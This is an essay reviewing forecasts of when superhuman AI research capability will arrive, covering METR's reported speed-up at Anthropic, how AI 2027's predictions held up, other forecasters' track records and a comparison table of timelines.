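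The methods give dates within about a year and a half of each other, but they share much of their evidence. Most of them use data from Anthropic, and some use its employees' estimates of their own speed. If those employees exaggerate more than they used to, several of the dates are too early. Most of the simple extrapolations leave out any further speed-up from AI, which would make their dates too late.

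All the authors now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo gave the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar reports that a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, gave a 19% chance that governments or companies would deliberately delay Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) by a year or more. When Oscar combined the panel's estimates with the AI Futures Project's dates, the medians moved seven to nine months later. The calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether AI is coming early or late. A delay of that size matters much more to a forecast for 2027 than to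 one for the end of 2039.

### What to do after a surprise

If the finding is accurate and the model is sound, it is right to keep only the runs that match the finding. But the finding had a 4% chance under the model, which is a reason to doubt both the finding and the model.

Suppose METR's investigation would report a speed-up of at least 1.7 in 80% of cases where AI had really caused one, and in 10% of cases where AI's contribution was smaller. With a 4% prior chance, 1,000 cases would include 40 real speed-ups, of which METR would report 32. The other 960 cases would produce 96 false alarms, so only 32 of the 128 reports, or 25%, would be correct. If the false alarm rate were 2% instead of 10%, about 63% of the reports would be correct.

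So the false-alarm rate matters most in the calculation. Tadepalli's argument that experiment compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration is a reason to set that rate fairly high. But the 4% chance of such a speed-up came from a model that its own authors don't fully trust. Someone who had started at 15% would be 59% confident in the report, even with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

The model's structure may also be wrong. Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure of the model and thought a speed-up this large had a 30% chance of happening if the model was wrong. If the speed-up is real, their confidence in the model should fall from 90% to 55%. They should then give nearly half the weight to forecasts made some other way, though the surprise alone doesn't show whether those forecasts should be earlier or later than the model's. Lifland and colleagues used simpler methods alongside the filtered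 model. They also looked for the mistake in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

Research taste offers another check on the surviving runs. In the median run that matches a 1.7-fold speed-up, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Results from direct tests are mixed. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up on promising ideas too early, and those in Epoch AI's test mistook lucky results for progress. If AI's taste was below the median researcher's, the surviving runs put AI further ahead than it really was, and February 2027 is too early.

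The runs that match only the November figure tend to show very steep growth. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later.

### Do people revise more readily towards early dates?

Tadepalli calls people's revisions "suspiciously asymmetric" because they react more to news that points to an early explosion than to news that points to a late one. After METR's report, some people posted that they felt physically ill.

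Upward revisions can be larger than downward ones without the forecaster being biased. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, and thinks there is a 4% chance of a report that would raise this to 70%. To be consistent, they must plan to lower it to about 18% if no such report appears, so they would either go up 50 points or down 2. They would be biased if they made the large revision when alarming news arrived but never made the small ones when it didn't. A forecaster with this bias would ignore the sort of news in Tadepalli's other evidence, such as the modest uplift in OpenAI's survey and Google DeepMind's return to the front.

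Some forecasters do revise towards later dates, or at least away from very early ones. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August of that year. He reported that progress had been faster than the historical rate but not that fast. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast later in 2025, mostly because it had a better model. All three of its revisions in 2026 were towards earlier dates, largely because of new evidence. If each revision is equally likely to go either way, three in a row will go the same way a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence of bias.

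Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many people should have revised their dates months before they did, because AI companies had already described how fast they were going. He also worries that some people are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. Assuming no slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

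Forecasters could settle much of this by writing down in advance how much each possible result would change their forecasts. For example, if METR repeats its assessment, they could say beforehand what they would conclude from a speed-up of 1.2, 1.7 or 2.5.

### How *AI 2027* has held up

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, checked its numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They calculated how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario. In February 2026, the overall pace was about 65% of the scenario's.

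The predictions varied widely in accuracy. In the story, AI scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025, up from 72%. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June, but its revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

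The overall grade, and therefore the forecast, also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by category gave 58–66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The story's takeoff starts at the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, reaching that point would take 32 months, until December 2027, and at 84% it would take 25 months, until May 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred a later date of mid-2028 because they expected growth in training compute and staff to slow.

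The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in practice. The group's own estimate of uplift, the measure closest to an intelligence explosion, was only 17% of what the story predicted. One of the story's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The story predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

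Later data raised the grade to about 75% in July 2026 and to 70–90% in August. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. METR's report then showed that AI's effect on research, which had been furthest behind, was ahead of the story's schedule. Some of that change may be due to how the effect was measured, since the February figure was the group's own estimate of uplift, while the November figure came from an investigation inside the company that seemed to be moving fastest.

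*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check from the autumn of 2025, was more favorable than the authors' own assessment. It put progress about one month behind schedule, because the predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September. Five months of the story had therefore taken six, which is 83% of the predicted pace.

The story's political predictions were less accurate. In the story, China centralises its AI companies and computing power by mid-2026, but Nardo (2026) points out in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. Nardo expects politics to matter more from now on and to be harder to predict. That is a particular problem for the November forecasts, which leave out the political decision that could most easily make them wrong.

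### How other forecasters have done

Most other people expected slower progress than *AI 2027* did, and on many measures they were wrong. Todd compared forecasts with events over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

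Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI's AI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

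The errors went in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of forecasts for that year. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%, but they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

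This record is a good reason to move forecasts of test scores and revenue earlier, but a weaker reason to do the same for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, because the largest forecasting errors were on problems with checkable answers. Forecasters disagree about whether skill at those problems carries over to the rest of AI research.

### Forecasts and the events they refer to

Mowshowitz lists six things people may mean by "timelines", including the time until AI has a particular capability, until it affects the physical world, until humans are no longer involved in AI research, and until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The table therefore shows which event each forecast is for. It includes the forecasting group Sentinel's new date, given in *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), and a combined estimate from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where anyone can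 forecast.

Every percentage in the last column is an inference from what the forecaster said about other dates.

| Forecaster | Event | Stated forecast | Chance by the end of 2039 (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | Probably in 2027 | Above 50% |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI, without a deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 | Above 76% for Kokotajlo, from his early-2026 forecast |
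| Zvi Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Below 50% in 2027 | Above 50%, without a slowdown |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government, if nothing slows progress | One in three within a year | At least 33% |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Above 50% |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028, previously 2031 | Above 50%, if the date is a median |
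| Metaculus and Manifold, December 2025 | Artificial general intelligence, combining several questions | 50% by 2030 | Above 50% |
| Toby Ord | AI that dramatically changes civilisation | Median 2038 | Slightly above 50% |
| Ege Erdil | An explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | At least 20% |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | Slightly below 50% |
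| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind | Median about 2054 | Navier–Stokes solved in 2026, with a computer-checked proof |
| LEAP expert panel | AI in 2030 most resembles a "rapid progress" scenario | 23% of the panel will think so | No figure |
| METR's forecasting study, 2025 | AI progress becomes three times as fast, if AI beats people at month-long research projects | 20.5% (experts), 18% (superforecasters) | No figure |

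A median before the end of 2039 means only that the forecaster puts the chance by then above 50%. It could be 55% or 95%, depending on how much probability the forecaster gives to later dates or to "never".

LEAP is a panel of experts who regularly forecast AI for the Forecasting Research Institute. On average, they predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid-progress scenario in a 2030 vote. *Introducing LEAP* originally presented this as the probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected it after a critic objected. The figure isn't a probability because an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the scenario gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance of a unanimous vote for it, even though only the second thinks rapid progress could well happen.

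METR's figures come from a study of how evidence would change people's forecasts (METR, 2025). The two groups moved closer together when they imagined AI that outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. Imagining the same result on day-long projects would have given them little new information, since many already expected it by 2027.

The 2023 survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) is now mainly of historical interest. The 2,778 AI researchers surveyed forecast when machines would do every task better than people and when every occupation would be automated. Their combined forecast gave the first event a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives about 35% by the end of 2039. The median date for the second event was 2116, which AI Impacts reports was 48 years earlier than in the survey a year before. AI Impacts' *How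 should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* later combined the two questions and put the median expert's forecast at 20% by 2048, which implies less than 20% by the end of 2039. The same researchers' answers can therefore support a figure of about 35% or one below 20% for the end of 2039, depending on the analysis.

### Which disagreements are about facts

Erdil and Kokotajlo answered the same question, so their disagreement is about facts. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project also disagree about the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but their probabilities may be only a few points apart.

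Christiano's forecast is consistent with the AI Futures Project's, although it describes a gloomier event and gives it a lower probability. AI that could overthrow a government is probably harder to build than AI that matches top experts, so the same person could give the first a one in three chance within a year and the second about 50%.

Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 are harder to compare, because Patel's date is for AI that matches every expert and Erdil's is for AI that has replaced every worker. The second could come years after the first, since companies would still have to build the robots and data centres and reorganise their work around them. If Erdil expects that to take three years, his date for expert-level AI is about 2037, seven years after Patel's. If he expects it to take ten, the two agree. The 20% probability he gives to the years before 2029 suggests that at least some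 of the disagreement is real.

Ord's median is later mainly because he gives weight to a wide range of expert opinion, including people who expect a long wait, and he would probably be less sure than the AI Futures Project about any of these milestones. A smaller reason is that the event he forecasts may come later than the others, since a Superhuman AI Researcher could exist for some time before civilisation changes dramatically.

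Tadepalli disagrees with the group about how soon Top-Expert-Dominating AI would follow the Superhuman AI Researcher. Someone could accept the group's date for the first milestone and still expect the second many years later, because AI would first have to gather data in other fields. A forecast for only one of the milestones would not show this disagreement.

Erdil and Kokotajlo both forecast whether such an AI would exist by the end of 2028. Someone who had trusted them equally should then give Erdil's forecast at least 62% of the weight if no such AI exists, or Kokotajlo's at least 71% if one does.
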